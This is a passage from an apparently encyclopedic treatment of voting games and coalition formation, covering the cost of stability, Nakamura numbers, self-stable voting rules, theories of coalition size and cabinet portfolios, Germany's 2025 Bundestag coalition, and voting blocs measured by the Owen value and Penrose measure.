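The same reasoning works for any rule under which any q of n equal players can win. Paying everyone 1/q gives every winning coalition at least one unit, at a total of n/q. No smaller total is enough. If the players sit in a circle, each of the n coalitions of q neighbours needs at least one unit. Each player belongs to q of these coalitions, so q times the total is at least n. The cost of stability is therefore n/q − 1. In a committee of 101 that decides by simple majority, it is about 0.98, almost as much as the prize. It is ½ if two-thirds of the members must agree and the number of members is divisible by three, and zero if all members must agree.

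| Game | Veto players | Core | Cost of stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| [4; 3,2,2] | none | empty | ½ |
| [5; 3,2,2] | player 1 | (1,0,0) | 0 |
| [7; 3,2,2] | all three | every division | 0 |
| [5; 3,2,2,1] | none | empty | ½ |

Adding a fourth member with one vote to the veto game takes away player 1's veto, which raises the cost of stability from zero to ½. The cheapest stable payments are ½ each to players 1, 2 and 3, and nothing to player 4.

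In a weighted game whose quota is more than half the votes, the cost is always below one unit, because paying each player their weight divided by the quota is enough. The cost can be higher under rules that weights cannot express. Suppose seven members sit on seven committees of three, with each member on three committees and any two committees sharing one member. A coalition wins if it contains a whole committee. Each committee needs one unit and each member counts towards three committees, so the total must be at least 7/3, which is reached by paying each member a third of a unit. The cost is therefore 7/3 − 1 = 4/3. Bachrach and colleagues showed that the cost is at most √n − 1 for any proper simple game with n players.

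### Choosing among several policies

Many votes choose a policy rather than divide a prize. Suppose a committee has a finite list of alternatives, and one alternative beats another if every member of some winning coalition prefers it. The core is now the set of unbeaten alternatives. In 1979 the game theorist Kenjiro Nakamura proved when an unbeaten alternative must exist.

The Nakamura number of a voting rule is the smallest number of winning coalitions that have no member in common. If a player has a veto, every winning coalition includes that player, so the number is infinite. Nakamura proved that, as long as no individual's preferences form a cycle, an unbeaten alternative exists whatever the voters' preferences if and only if there are fewer alternatives than the Nakamura number.

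Suppose that every alternative is beaten by another. Moving from each alternative to one that beats it eventually leads back to an earlier one, because there are finitely many alternatives. This makes a cycle, and a winning coalition supports each step. If there are fewer alternatives than the Nakamura number, these coalitions share a member, whose own preferences would have to form a cycle.

For the other direction, suppose k winning coalitions have no common member. We can arrange k alternatives in a circle and assign each coalition one step, which is a preference for one alternative over the next. Every voter is outside at least one coalition, so each voter can break the circle at that coalition's step and rank the alternatives in order from there. This ranking supports all the other steps, so every step has the support of its winning coalition and the alternatives form a cycle. Any further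 alternatives can go at the bottom of everyone's ranking, where they are beaten too.

If any q of n voters can win, with q more than half of n but less than n, the Nakamura number is ⌈n/(n−q)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. Each coalition of q voters leaves out n − q, and k coalitions have no common member only if every voter is left out of at least one, which requires k(n − q) to be at least n. Simple majority rule therefore has a Nakamura number of 3, except with four voters, where it is 4. The number is also 4 with 100 voters and a threshold of 67, so a stable outcome is guaranteed with three alternatives but not with four.

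Four voters who need three votes can show exactly where the trouble starts. Suppose they rank the alternatives a, b, c and d as follows:

| Voter | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| 1 | a, b, c, d |
| 2 | b, c, d, a |
| 3 | c, d, a, b |
| 4 | d, a, b, c |

Voters 1, 3 and 4 prefer a to b. Voters 1, 2 and 4 prefer b to c, voters 1, 2 and 3 prefer c to d, and voters 2, 3 and 4 prefer d to a. Every alternative therefore loses to another by three votes to one. Without d, a still beats b and b still beats c, but only voters 2 and 3 prefer c to a. That is one vote short of the three needed, so a is unbeaten.

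The cycle depends on voters not looking ahead. Suppose b is the current policy and somebody proposes a. Voter 1 prefers a to b, but if a is adopted, the other three can replace it with d, which voter 1 likes least. A cautious voter 1 would therefore vote against the change, and b would survive. By the same reasoning, each of the four policies would survive if it were already in place.

A proper rule with no veto player must allow deadlock if it is to rule out cycles among three alternatives. If it never allows deadlock, its Nakamura number is exactly 3, so three alternatives can produce a cycle. The number is more than 2 because any two winning coalitions overlap. To find three with no common member, take a minimal winning coalition S and one of its members, i. Without i, the rest of S loses, so the coalition of i and everyone outside S must win. That coalition overlaps S only in i, and since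 i has no veto, a third coalition wins without i.

### Rules that decide their own replacement

In *Choosing How to Choose* (2000, final version 2004), Barbera and Jackson ask which voting rules would survive a vote held under those same rules. Each voter in their model knows only the probability that they will favour change on future issues, and judges a rule by how often they expect it to give them the outcome they want. A rule that requires s votes for change is self-stable if there is no other threshold that at least s voters would prefer.

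Voters who are all equally likely to favour change agree that simple majority is best. They can disagree when some are more likely to favour change than others. Suppose that three cautious voters each favour change with probability 0.1 and two keen voters each favour it with probability 0.9. Under simple majority, a cautious voter gets the preferred outcome 84% of the time. If change required four votes, this would rise to 91%. The three cautious voters are a majority, so they can raise the threshold to four. Afterwards only the two keen voters want to lower it, and they would need four votes to do so.

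Simple majority could also survive in this group if changing the voting rule needed four votes, because only three people want a change. Barbera and Jackson define a constitution as a pair of rules, one for ordinary business and one for changing the ordinary rule. They prove that every society has a self-stable constitution, but they call using the same rule for both purposes "dangerously simplistic", because many societies have no self-stable constitution of that kind.

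A stricter rule for ordinary decisions offers little protection if a smaller majority can change it. California used to require a two-thirds majority of voters to approve school bonds, but a simple majority could change that requirement. In 2000 voters passed Proposition 39, which lowered the threshold to 55%. The proposition received 53.4% of the vote, which would not have been enough to approve a school bond even under the new rule.

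In *Centralization and Stability in Formal Constitutions*, Gafni (2025) doubts that a separate amending rule gives much protection. Whoever controls ordinary decisions may also control budgets, appointments and emergency powers, and can use them to make the amending rule irrelevant.

### Which rules survive when votes are unequal

Barbera and Jackson consider only rules that treat all voters alike. Azrieli and Kim (2016), in *On the self-(in)stability of weighted majority rules*, allow unequal weights and find that only a few rules, of a particular form, are self-stable. Gafni arrives at the same class from different assumptions. He requires a rule to survive whatever the voters jointly expect about future issues, and assumes that indifferent voters keep the existing rule. The weighted rules that survive are those whose minimal winning coalitions have at most two members.

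A winning pair cannot find a replacement rule that both members prefer, because the existing rule already gives them what they want when they agree, and any rule satisfies exactly one of them when they disagree. A larger coalition may find a rule that all its members prefer. Suppose that three players must all agree, and that they expect two of them to favour each future proposal and one to oppose it, with each equally likely to be the opponent. Every proposal fails under unanimity, so each player is satisfied a third of the time. Majority rule would pass every proposal and satisfy each player two-thirds of the time, so all three would vote to give up their vetoes.

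In a proper game, any two winning coalitions overlap. If every minimal winning coalition also has at most two members, then either one player is a dictator, every winning coalition must include one particular player and a partner, or any two members of a group of three can win. Only the last case has no veto player.

Even that exception depends on what indifferent voters do. Suppose that three players are each equally likely to want yes or no on every issue, independently of one another. Under majority rule, each gets the outcome they want three-quarters of the time. If players 1 and 2 change the rule so that a proposal passes only when both of them support it, player 3's share falls to a half but theirs stays the same, so they are indifferent to the change. Gafni proves that if indifferent voters may support a replacement, dictatorship is the only simple game that is certain to survive under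 these expectations.

Héctor Hermida-Rivera's *Minimal Stable Voting Rules* assumes instead that players care only about their own power. Their preferences over rules satisfy four axioms:

- **Non-dominance:** no rule is better than another for some players and worse for none.
- **Anonymity:** only a player's position in the rule matters, not the player's name.
- **Null player:** a player is indifferent among all the rules in which they are null.
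- **Swing player:** a player prefers any rule in which they are sometimes critical to any rule in which they are null.

A rule is minimal stable if no replacement would benefit some member of a minimal winning coalition without harming another member. The main theorem is that every minimal stable rule has a veto player.

The proof uses two kinds of takeover. If all players with any power have equal power, a minimal winning coalition can make itself the only minimal winning coalition. In the any-two game, players 1 and 2 can exclude player 3, which raises their Shapley–Shubik shares from 1/3 to 1/2. If power is unequal and nobody has a veto, some minimal winning coalition has a member who would gain by exchanging positions with an outsider. In the four-player game [5; 3,2,2,1], players 2, 3 and 4 can win together and swap player 4's one vote for player 1's three. Player 4's share rises from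 1/12 to 5/12, while players 2 and 3 lose nothing.

A rule with only one minimal winning coalition is always minimal stable. Outsiders have no power to lose, so by non-dominance any change that matters must harm a member of the coalition, who can veto it. Other rules with veto players may or may not be stable. The veto game [5; 3,2,2] is stable if players judge their power by the Shapley–Shubik index, because no other three-player rule gives player 1 or player 2 more power without giving the other less. If players believed that everyone who is ever critical has equal power, players 1 and 2 would both gain by excluding player 3.

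Non-dominance explains why unanimity among three players is stable here but not in Gafni's model. If power has a fixed total, no player can gain unless another loses. The Penrose measure has no fixed total, and moving from unanimity to majority rule raises each player's measure from 1/4 to 1/2. Players who cared about that measure would all support the change.

### Parties as veto players

Most constitutions look unstable under this theory if each legislator is a separate player. A two-thirds requirement for amendments gives no individual a veto, and legislators can usually use the amending rule to change the rule itself. Yet countries seldom change their voting rules by legal means. *Minimal Stable Voting Rules* attributes this to political parties, each of which acts as a single player because its members vote together.

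In this model, a constitution is stable if the amending rule has only one minimal winning coalition and everyone with power over ordinary decisions belongs to it. With the seats they held in 2025, the Republicans could pass ordinary laws in both chambers of the US Congress without the Democrats, but neither party could amend the Constitution without the other. The Republicans could therefore veto any amendment that reduced their power. In the Chinese legislature elected for 2018 to 2023, the Communist Party held 2,119 of the 2,980 seats, more than the 1,987 needed for an amendment, so it could pass both ordinary laws and amendments alone.

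These examples fit the theory but do not show that parties developed for this reason. The American example also leaves out changes in the distribution of seats. The Republicans had 218 seats in the House of Representatives and the Democrats 213, so losing three seats to the Democrats would have ended the Republican majority without any change in the rules. A party that may be in opposition after the next election has reason to consider how a rule would affect it then too.

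## How large winning coalitions are, and who joins them, 1961 onward

If the winners can divide a prize as they like and nobody has a veto, a better offer from outside can break up any winning coalition. The sociologist William Gamson avoided this endless bidding in *A Theory of Coalition Formation* (1961) by assuming that people already expect each member to demand a share in proportion to the resources, such as votes, that the member brings.

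In the any-two game [4; 3,2,2], player 2 would receive 2/5 of the prize in a coalition with player 1, but half in a coalition with player 3. Player 3 is in the same position, so players 2 and 3 choose each other. Player 1 is left out because it has the most votes, which would entitle it to a larger share of the prize than its partner.

A player with w votes in a coalition with W votes customarily receives the share w/W. A player's own votes are fixed, so this share is largest when W is smallest. The winning coalition with the fewest votes, which Gamson called the "cheapest", therefore gives each member the largest share they can get in any winning coalition. If there is only one such coalition, it is stable, even in games with an empty core, because no outsider can offer its members more than the customary share.

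Gamson's prediction depends on the weights as well as on the list of winning coalitions. With the equivalent weights [2; 1,1,1], all three pairs have the same total weight, so the prediction is not unique. He also limited the theory to situations in which nobody can win alone or has a veto.

Gamson argued that his theory fitted early experiments with groups of three, and that game theory as it then stood could not describe how real coalitions form. Gamson's theory and game theory later came closer together. Shenoy's *On Coalition Formation in Simple Games* (1978) restated Gamson's theory mathematically, along with an earlier one by the sociologist Theodore Caplow. Breton, Ortuño-Ortin and Weber extended Gamson's game to infinitely many players.

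### Riker's size principle

The political scientist William Riker reached a similar conclusion without assuming proportional shares. According to the size principle in his book *The Theory of Political Coalitions* (1962), if a game is zero-sum and allows side payments, and its players are rational and perfectly informed, only minimum winning coalitions form.

For a fixed prize, the argument is short. Suppose that a winning coalition has a member it does not need, and that this member receives something. The others can expel that member, still win, and divide the freed share among themselves. This works only if:

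- the prize does not shrink when the member leaves;
- the others can transfer the freed share to one another;
- they know that they can win without the member.

The argument rules out coalitions with paid members who are not needed, but it does not narrow down the rest. It therefore allows all three pairs in the any-two game, while Gamson's rule selects only the pair with the fewest votes.

In a general zero-sum game, the losers pay the winners, and an outsider may pay to join the winning coalition. In *A Research Note on the Size of Winning Coalitions*, Butterworth (1971) examined how a coalition's total winnings relate to what each member gets. Suppose that in a game with five players, any three can take 30 from the other two, while any four can take only 20 from the fifth. The two outsiders would lose 15 each, so one of them offers to join the three and pay them 12. The three original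 members now share 20 + 12 = 32 instead of 30, and the newcomer loses 12 instead of 15. The larger coalition wins less in total, but everyone in it is better off. This objection applies less to cabinet posts, because opposition parties get none but don't have to give up anything else.

### A margin for unreliable votes

Riker expected real politicians to build coalitions only as large as they believe will ensure victory. If they are unsure how many votes they have, they may take in more members than the rules require.

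In a committee of nine, five votes win a prize of one unit. The members of a coalition promise to vote yes and agree to share the prize equally, but each keeps that promise only with some probability, independently of the others. Outsiders always vote no. The table gives the coalition's chance of winning and, in brackets, each member's expected share.

| Size of coalition | Each vote 90% reliable | Each vote 80% reliable |
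|---|---|---|
| 5 | 59% (0.118) | 33% (0.066) |
| 6 | 89% (0.148) | 66% (0.109) |
| 7 | 97% (0.139) | 85% (0.122) |
| 8 | 99% (0.124) | 94% (0.118) |

If members are 90% reliable, a sixth member raises the chance of winning by half and is well worth including, but a seventh adds too little to justify including it. If they are 80% reliable, the best size is seven. The extra members are rational insurance, but they make the size principle harder to test, because a researcher who sees seven members cannot easily tell whether the extra ones are insurance or the theory has failed.

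### When to join the leading bloc

Coalitions often grow in stages. For example, two candidates for a party's nomination may each have a bloc of delegates but no majority, and compete for the delegates who are still uncommitted. Steven Brams and José Garriga-Picó studied when uncommitted voters choose a side in *Bandwagons in Coalition Formation* (1975), as did Philip Straffin in *The Bandwagon Curve* (1977).

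A delegate who commits early may join the losing bloc. If the delegate waits, both blocs may come to need that one vote to win, and the delegate can then demand a lot for it. But one bloc may win before that happens.

A simplified example shows the trade-off. In a committee of nine, blocs X and Y each need five members to win, and the winning bloc normally gives each member 0.2 of the prize. Uncommitted voters other than V join one at a time, choosing a bloc by coin toss, and V can reconsider whether to join after each move. If V is the last uncommitted voter and each bloc has four members, V can demand half the prize.

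| Members of X and Y | Others uncommitted | V joins X | V joins Y | V waits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 2 | 3 | 0.175 | 0.100 | 0.225 |
| 3 and 3 | 2 | 0.150 | 0.150 | 0.250 |
| 4 and 2 | 2 | 0.200 | 0.050 | 0.125 |
| 4 and 3 | 1 | 0.200 | 0.100 | 0.250 |

With X at 4 and Y at 3, V can join X and be sure of 0.2. If V waits, the other voter is equally likely to join X, which leaves V with nothing, or Y, which makes V's vote worth 0.5. Waiting is therefore worth 0.25 on average.

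At 4 and 2, waiting is much riskier. Half the time, the next voter completes X's majority and V gets nothing. Otherwise the position becomes 4 and 3, which is worth 0.25 to V. Waiting is therefore worth 0.125 on average, so V should join X immediately.

X has four members in both cases and only its rival's size differs, so the decision depends on the sizes of both blocs. A bandwagon curve marks the combinations of sizes at which joining the leader becomes the best choice. If other uncommitted voters make the same calculation, they all hurry to join once the leader crosses the curve. The curve's position depends on how much the last voter can demand. If V could get only a quarter of the prize at 4 and 4, waiting at 4 and 3 would be worth 0.125, and V would join X there too.

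### Parties that care about policy

In *Conflict of Interest* (1970), the political scientist Robert Axelrod dropped the earlier assumption that any two players are equally willing to work together. He ordered parties on a policy scale, usually from left to right, and expected neighbours to form coalitions because they have fewer conflicts to settle. A coalition is connected if it leaves no gap in the order. A connected coalition that wins is a minimal connected winning coalition if no member can leave without making it lose or opening a gap.

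Suppose parties A, B, C and D stand in that order from left to right and have 30, 5, 25 and 40 of 100 seats. A and C can win with 55 seats, but B lies between them. Axelrod's theory therefore allows {A,B,C}, with 60 seats, as well as {C,D}, with 65. A and C don't need B's votes, but they will probably have to settle on a policy near B's anyway, so they give up little on policy by including B. Riker's argument implies that A and C would leave B out, because B would take a share of the posts.

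Later spatial models, which treat policies as points on a line or in a space, also explain why a government may have no majority. Suppose that a left, a centre and a right party have 30, 40 and 30 seats, and the centre party governs alone and passes its preferred policy. The other two parties have 60 seats between them, but the centre and right would oppose any move to the left, and the centre and left would oppose any move to the right, so 70 members would be against either change. If parties care only about policy, the centre party needs no coalition partner.

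The centre party has no veto here, since left and right could outvote it together, but it is safe because they disagree. Nakamura's theorem allows for cycles because it covers every possible set of preferences. But on a single line, no position beats that of the median legislator, who has half the chamber on either side.

With two independent issues, such as taxes and immigration, there is often no such position. In *Making and Breaking Governments* (1996), Michael Laver and Kenneth Shepsle restored some stability by assuming that each minister controls policy in one area. The opposition can then offer only the policies that particular ministers would carry out, not every compromise that would attract a majority. A party that is central on the most important issues may be able to govern alone, because its opponents do not trust one another with the ministries.

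Governing parties may also take in extra partners to protect themselves from one another. In the four-player game [5; 3,2,2,1], player 2 can bring down a government of players 1 and 2 by leaving, but if player 3 joins, neither player 2 nor player 3 can bring it down alone. Player 1 has to share the posts with another partner, but is less exposed to threats. Some decisions, such as amending the constitution, also need more than an ordinary majority, so a government planning such a change may want a partner whose votes it does not otherwise need.

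### What kinds of cabinet form

In *Multiparty Government* (1990), Michael Laver and Norman Schofield classified almost 200 cabinets formed between 1945 and 1987 in twelve European countries, all in parliaments where no party had a majority. About two in five were minimal winning coalitions. Slightly fewer were minority governments, and just under a quarter were oversized, meaning they included at least one party they did not need for a majority.

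The size principle fails in most cases as a universal rule, but it is still far better than a random guess. A parliament of five parties with no majority party has 31 possible governments, and often only a handful are minimal winning coalitions. If a theory narrows the 31 to five, and the actual government is among them two times in five, it does much better than five random picks, which would include the actual government about one time in six. Such a theory explains part of why parties form governments.

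Minority governments are harder to explain than oversized ones if parties care only about office, because such parties would not let a minority keep all the posts when they could take them. Parties sometimes allow this because they also care about policy, or because they may expect to lose votes at the next election if they share the blame for unpopular decisions. Oversized cabinets are easier to reconcile with Riker's theory. Unreliable votes can justify some of them, but a partner with 50 unnecessary seats is hard to explain that way.

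The count also ends in 1987. Many European parliaments have since split into more and smaller parties, which makes more coalitions possible, so the old proportions may not hold for a parliament elected today.

### Who gets the ministries

Evidence has supported Gamson's assumption about shares much better than his prediction about which coalition forms. The assumption, which political scientists now call Gamson's law, is that each party in a government receives ministries in proportion to the seats it contributes. Eric Browne and Mark Franklin tested it on European cabinets in 1973, and *Bargaining in legislatures over government formation* describes the finding from this and later tests, up to 2006, as remarkably robust.

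This success is puzzling because the standard bargaining models, which date from 1989, predict a bonus for the party that makes the first offer. If three parties are equally strong and any two can win, the proposing party needs to give one partner only a third of the prize, which is what the partner could expect if the talks started again. The proposer keeps the other two-thirds. The party that forms the government should therefore receive a share of the prize larger than its share of seats. But in the data, small partners tend to get slightly more than a proportional share and the largest party slightly less. Paul Warwick and James Druckman called this conflict between theory and evidence the "portfolio allocation paradox".

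In the CDU/CSU–FDP government that took office in West Germany in 1982, the FDP supplied only 53 of the coalition's 279 seats, although all three parties in that parliament had equal bargaining strength. The cabinet had 17 members, including the chancellor. The FDP got four of these posts, while Gamson's law predicts 3.2 and a model with equal bargaining strength and a bonus for the CDU/CSU as proposer predicts 5.7.

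Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. Stephen Ansolabehere and colleagues argued in *Voting Weights and Formateur Advantages in the Formation of Coalition Governments* (2005) that researchers should compare a party's share of ministries with its share of bargaining strength rather than its share of seats. A large party's share of seats is often much larger than its share of bargaining strength, so ministries given in proportion to seats can already include a bonus. They found such a bonus for the party forming the government, but this does not explain why the bonus so often brings that party's share of ministries back to its share of seats.

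Cox (2021), in *Non-Unitary Parties, Government Formation and Gamson's Law*, proposes an explanation based on the interests of individual legislators, whereas most bargaining models treat a party as one player. If every legislator whose vote the government needs expects something in return, a party with twice as many seats will need roughly twice as many rewards. In Cox's model, parties receive cabinet posts nearly in proportion to their seats, with smaller parties getting more than their proportional share. The model also predicts that Gamson's law should fit better where voters choose individual candidates rather than party lists, and Cox finds evidence for this.

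### The Bundestag elected in 2025

Germany's parliament, the Bundestag, has had 630 seats since the February 2025 election, so a majority needs 316. The Bundestag's *Fraktions- und Gruppenstärke* (2025), its official record of group sizes, lists 208 seats for the centre-right CDU/CSU, 152 for the far-right AfD, 120 for the centre-left SPD, 85 for the Greens and 64 for the Left. The SSW, which represents the Danish minority, has one seat and is a null player, because no combination of the other parties has exactly 315 seats.

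The five larger parties can form 16 majority coalitions, of which five are minimal. Each of the other 11 adds one or more parties to a minimal one. Pitz and Ferraz take the parties' left–right positions from a 2019 expert survey, on a scale from 0 to 10: the Left 1.43, the Greens 3.24, the SPD 3.62, the CDU/CSU 6.14 and the AfD 9.24. The range in the table is the distance between a coalition's leftmost and rightmost members.

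| Minimal winning coalition | Seats | Range | Connected | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDU/CSU, SPD | 328 | 2.52 | yes | formed in May 2025 |
| AfD, SPD, Left | 336 | 7.81 | no | others refuse the AfD |
| CDU/CSU, Greens, Left | 357 | 4.71 | no | CDU refuses the Left |
| AfD, SPD, Greens | 357 | 6.00 | no | others refuse the AfD |
| CDU/CSU, AfD | 360 | 3.10 | yes | others refuse the AfD |

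The AfD's group has since fallen to 150 members. This lowers the totals of its three coalitions by two seats each but does not change which coalitions win.

Gamson's theory predicts the government that formed, the CDU/CSU with the SPD, because each party's proportional share is largest with the other. The CDU/CSU's share is 63% with the SPD, but only 58% in either of its other two minimal coalitions. The SPD's share is 37% with the CDU/CSU, 36% with the AfD and the Left, and 34% with the AfD and the Greens. Riker's argument allows all five minimal coalitions, and the smallest is also the CDU/CSU with the SPD. Axelrod's theory allows two, and the narrower is the same coalition.

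The theories agree so much on this case that it does little to separate them. The parties' refusals alone are enough to explain the result. All the other parties refuse to govern with the AfD, and a CDU party conference in 2018 also ruled out coalitions with the Left, which leaves only one of the five minimal coalitions.

These refusals also turn both governing parties into veto players. Without the AfD and the Left, every majority must include both the CDU/CSU and the SPD. The Greens become a null player despite their 85 seats. Any division of the prize between the CDU/CSU and the SPD is then in the core, so the core does not determine how many ministries each should get.

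The cabinet that took office had 18 members, including the chancellor, Friedrich Merz of the CDU. The CDU/CSU held 11 posts and the SPD seven. Gamson's law predicts 11.4 and 6.6, so the cabinet was as close to proportional as whole posts allow. Dividing the posts by the Shapley–Shubik index would give each side nine if both the AfD and the Left are excluded as coalition partners, and would give the CDU/CSU 12.6 and the SPD 5.4 if only the AfD is. If all posts count equally, there is no sign that the CDU/CSU got a bonus for forming the government. The SPD, however, got the powerful finance ministry.

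The coalition's margin of 12 seats soon proved too small. On 6 May 2025, Merz received only 310 votes in the first ballot for chancellor, six short of a majority and 18 fewer than the coalition's seats. He won the second ballot later that day with 325. The vote was secret, so the parties could not identify the members who had broken the agreement.

A constitutional amendment needs 420 votes in the Bundestag, and even the CDU/CSU, SPD and Greens together have only 413. At the start of the term, the AfD and the Left had 216 seats between them, enough to block any amendment. In March 2025, before the new parliament met, the outgoing one used its old majorities to amend the constitution.

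Löwe (2026), in *Zoff bei Schwarz-Rot eskaliert*, reported on 30 November that disputes over pensions, taxes and the AfD had brought the government close to collapse. The SPD labour minister had introduced a pension bill without the CDU/CSU's agreement, and the CDU/CSU accused the SPD of breaking its word. In an October poll reported in *Umfrage*, a majority already expected the coalition to end early. Relations with the Left and the AfD were also in dispute, so the refusals that had made this coalition the only possible one were under strain.

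If the SPD left and the refusals held, no majority coalition could replace the present one. The CDU/CSU could try to govern alone with 208 seats. It contains the median legislator on the left–right scale, as the spatial theory of minority governments requires. The constitution would also help, because parliament can remove a chancellor only by electing a successor with at least 316 votes. Without the CDU/CSU, that would take the AfD, the SPD and either the Greens or the Left. But to pass laws, the minority government would need 108 votes from outside the CDU/CSU, and only the SPD and the AfD have that many on their own.

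## Blocs that vote as one, new members and quarrels, 1974 onward

The CDU and the CSU are separate parties, but they sit in the Bundestag as one group. Voters who agree to always vote the same way form a bloc. They pool their votes while the quota stays the same, which turns the game into one with fewer players. Whether they gain depends on the voting rule and on what they want from winning.

### When a merger pays

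Five voters with one vote each decide by simple majority, so the game is [3; 1,1,1,1,1] and each has a Shapley–Shubik index of 1/5. If two of them merge into a bloc, the game becomes [3; 2,1,1,1]. The bloc is the pivot when it arrives second or third of the four players, because its two votes then raise the total from one or two to at least three. Its index is therefore 1/2, compared with the 2/5 its two members had between them before merging.

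A merger has the opposite effect under unanimity. Three voters who must all agree each have 1/3 of the power. If two of them merge, they hold one veto instead of two. Two players remain, each with 1/2, so the partners' joint share falls from 2/3 to 1/2.

A merged pair's power under the Penrose measure always equals the sum of its members' power. With everyone else's votes fixed, a bloc of the two is critical if the proposal fails when both vote no and passes when both vote yes. In that case, if the partners switch from no to yes one after the other, exactly one of the two switches changes the result, whichever partner goes first. This gives one decisive switch for each order, and each depends on the other partner voting a particular way, which has probability 1/2. The partners' chances of being critical therefore add up to 1, the same as the bloc's. If the bloc is not critical, neither partner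 can be. In the unanimity example, two members with 1/4 each become a bloc with 1/2.

Felsenthal and Machover (2000), in *Annexations and Alliances*, distinguish voluntary blocs from annexations, as when a shareholder buys other people's voting shares. A voluntary bloc is worthwhile only if every partner gains, but in an annexation only the annexer's gain matters. An annexer never loses on the Shapley–Shubik index or the Penrose measure, but it can lose on the Banzhaf index. In [11; 6,5,1,1,1,1,1], the largest player has 33 of the 69 swings, or 47.8%. If it annexes one of the single votes, the game becomes [11; 7,5,1,1,1,1] and it has 17 of 36 swings, or 47.2%. Its Penrose measure rises from 33/64 to 34/64. Its share of the swings falls only because the remaining small players' measures double, from 1/64 to 2/64 each. Holler and Napel (2004) report that Felsenthal and Machover had already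 called the Banzhaf index "seriously flawed" in 1995 for failing tests of this kind.

### Dividing a prize among blocs and within them

A bloc that wins a prize has to divide it among its members. The mathematician Guillermo Owen proposed a method in 1977 that works in two steps, as Mascareñas-Pazos, Lorenzo-Freire and Alonso-Meijide (2025), in *Enriching the Felsenthal index with a priori unions for decision-making processes*, describe:

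- Treat each bloc as one player and give it its Shapley–Shubik share.
- Divide that share among the members according to what each group of them could achieve with the other blocs, if the rest of their own bloc stayed out.

A shortcut that gives the same answer is to consider only the orderings in which each bloc's members arrive consecutively, and take the share of these in which the player is the pivot.

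In the any-two game [4; 3,2,2], a bloc of players 2 and 3 has four votes and wins alone. Player 1's share falls from 1/3 to zero, and players 2 and 3 get half each. Player 1 is the pivot only in the orders 2, 1, 3 and 3, 1, 2, and the bloc rules these out because no one can come between its members.

In the veto game [5; 3,2,2], a bloc of players 2 and 3 cannot win alone, but player 1 cannot win without it. Each side gets 1/2, so players 2 and 3 receive 1/4 each instead of the 1/6 they would get without a bloc. If player 1 forms a bloc with player 2 instead, the bloc gets everything, with 3/4 going to player 1 and 1/4 to player 2. Player 1 gets more because it could also win with player 3, whereas player 2 could not.

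Robert Aumann and Jacques Drèze had proposed a different rule in 1974. They treated each bloc as a separate game, in which members divide only what the bloc can win by itself. If players 1 and 2 form a bloc in the veto game, they then split its winnings equally, since each needs the other and player 1's alternative no longer counts.

| Game and bloc | Owen value of players 1, 2, 3 | Aumann–Drèze value |
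|---|---|---|
| [4; 3,2,2], 2 with 3 | 0, 1/2, 1/2 | 0, 1/2, 1/2 |
| [5; 3,2,2], 2 with 3 | 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 | 0, 0, 0 |
| [5; 3,2,2], 1 with 2 | 3/4, 1/4, 0 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 |

The Aumann–Drèze rule suits a bloc that is the final coalition, such as a government whose members have stopped looking for other partners, while Owen's value suits a bloc that has yet to bargain with outsiders. Sergiu Hart and Mordecai Kurz took the second view in 1983. In their model, players form blocs to improve their position in bargaining over the whole prize, so Owen's value can be used to compare the blocs a player might join. In the veto game, player 1 gets 2/3 if nobody forms a bloc, 3/4 if it forms a bloc with one other player, and 1/2 if the other two form a bloc. Player 2 gets 1/4 with either partner, so it has no reason to prefer player 3, even though player 3 would get nothing if player 2 joined player 1.

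The 2025 paper applies Owen's two steps to an index that Dan Felsenthal introduced in 2016. Felsenthal's index assumes that only the winning coalitions with the fewest members form, that these are all equally likely, and that their members share equally. In the four-player game [5; 3,2,2,1], the smallest winning coalitions are {1,2} and {1,3}, so the players get 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 and 0. Mascareñas-Pazos and colleagues first count the winning coalitions with the fewest blocs. Then, within each bloc, they count the smallest groups of members that can win with the other blocs.

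If players 3 and 4 form a bloc with three votes, any two of player 1, player 2 and the bloc can win, so each gets 1/3. The bloc needs only player 3's two votes to win with player 1, but it needs all three to win with player 2. Player 3 therefore gets 1/4 and player 4 gets 1/12. Owen's value gives the same shares here. The ordinary Shapley–Shubik shares are 5/12, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/12, so the two partners gain nothing by forming the bloc, while player 2, who did not join, gains 1/12 at player 1's expense.

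The International Monetary Fund has blocs of this kind. Member countries cast their own votes on the Board of Governors, but on the Executive Board each of 25 directors casts the votes of a whole constituency, which may contain one country or many. Mascareñas-Pazos and colleagues calculated both indices for 188 countries, using the votes of March 2025 and a quota of 50%. The smallest winning coalitions have nine countries on the Board of Governors and seven constituencies on the Executive Board. The number of countries with any power falls from 77 on the Board of Governors to 38 on the Executive Board. The United States, Japan, China and Germany gain power from the grouping, while France and the United Kingdom fall to about a quarter of the level of those four. Guatemala, which ranks 83rd by voting weight, enters the top ten by power.

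These figures depend heavily on the assumption that no coalition larger than the minimum ever forms. This assumption leaves 111 countries with no power on the Board of Governors, including many whose votes would decide the result in a coalition of ten or more.

### Influence inside and outside an alliance

Members who care about policy cannot share out a bloc's influence as they would a prize. Each member's influence now runs through the bloc's internal decision. Felsenthal and Machover call a bloc with its own internal voting rule an alliance, and show that a member's influence on the final result is a product:

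member's Penrose measure inside the bloc × bloc's Penrose measure outside.

The first factor is the chance that the member decides how the bloc votes, which depends only on the partners' votes. The second is the chance that the bloc decides the result, which depends only on the outsiders' votes. The two events are independent, so their probabilities multiply.

Six voters need four votes to pass a proposal, and each has a Penrose measure of 5/16. If three of them form a bloc, the bloc is critical unless all three outsiders vote no, so its measure is 7/8, less than the members' combined 15/16. But if the members decide the bloc's vote by majority, each is critical inside the bloc with probability 1/2 and has an influence of 1/2 × 7/8 = 7/16, more than before. Under a unanimity rule, each would have only 1/4 × 7/8 = 7/32, less than before.

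The reverse can also happen. In [11; 6,5,1,1,1,1,1], a bloc of the largest player and two small ones has a measure of 36/64, which is 1/64 more than its members' total when they vote separately. But any internal rule that gives the small players influence leaves the largest player with at most 3/4 of the influence inside the bloc, so its final influence is at most 27/64, compared with 33/64 alone.

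Two voters can never both gain from an alliance, because their bloc's measure is the sum of their own, and inside the bloc either each has 1/2 or one has all the power. Three voters can all gain. Suppose two have equal measures r and the third has no more than r. A bloc of all three has measure 2r + s, where s is the third voter's measure after the first two merge. Majority rule inside the bloc gives each member r + s/2, so all three gain unless the merger of the first two has made the third a null player.

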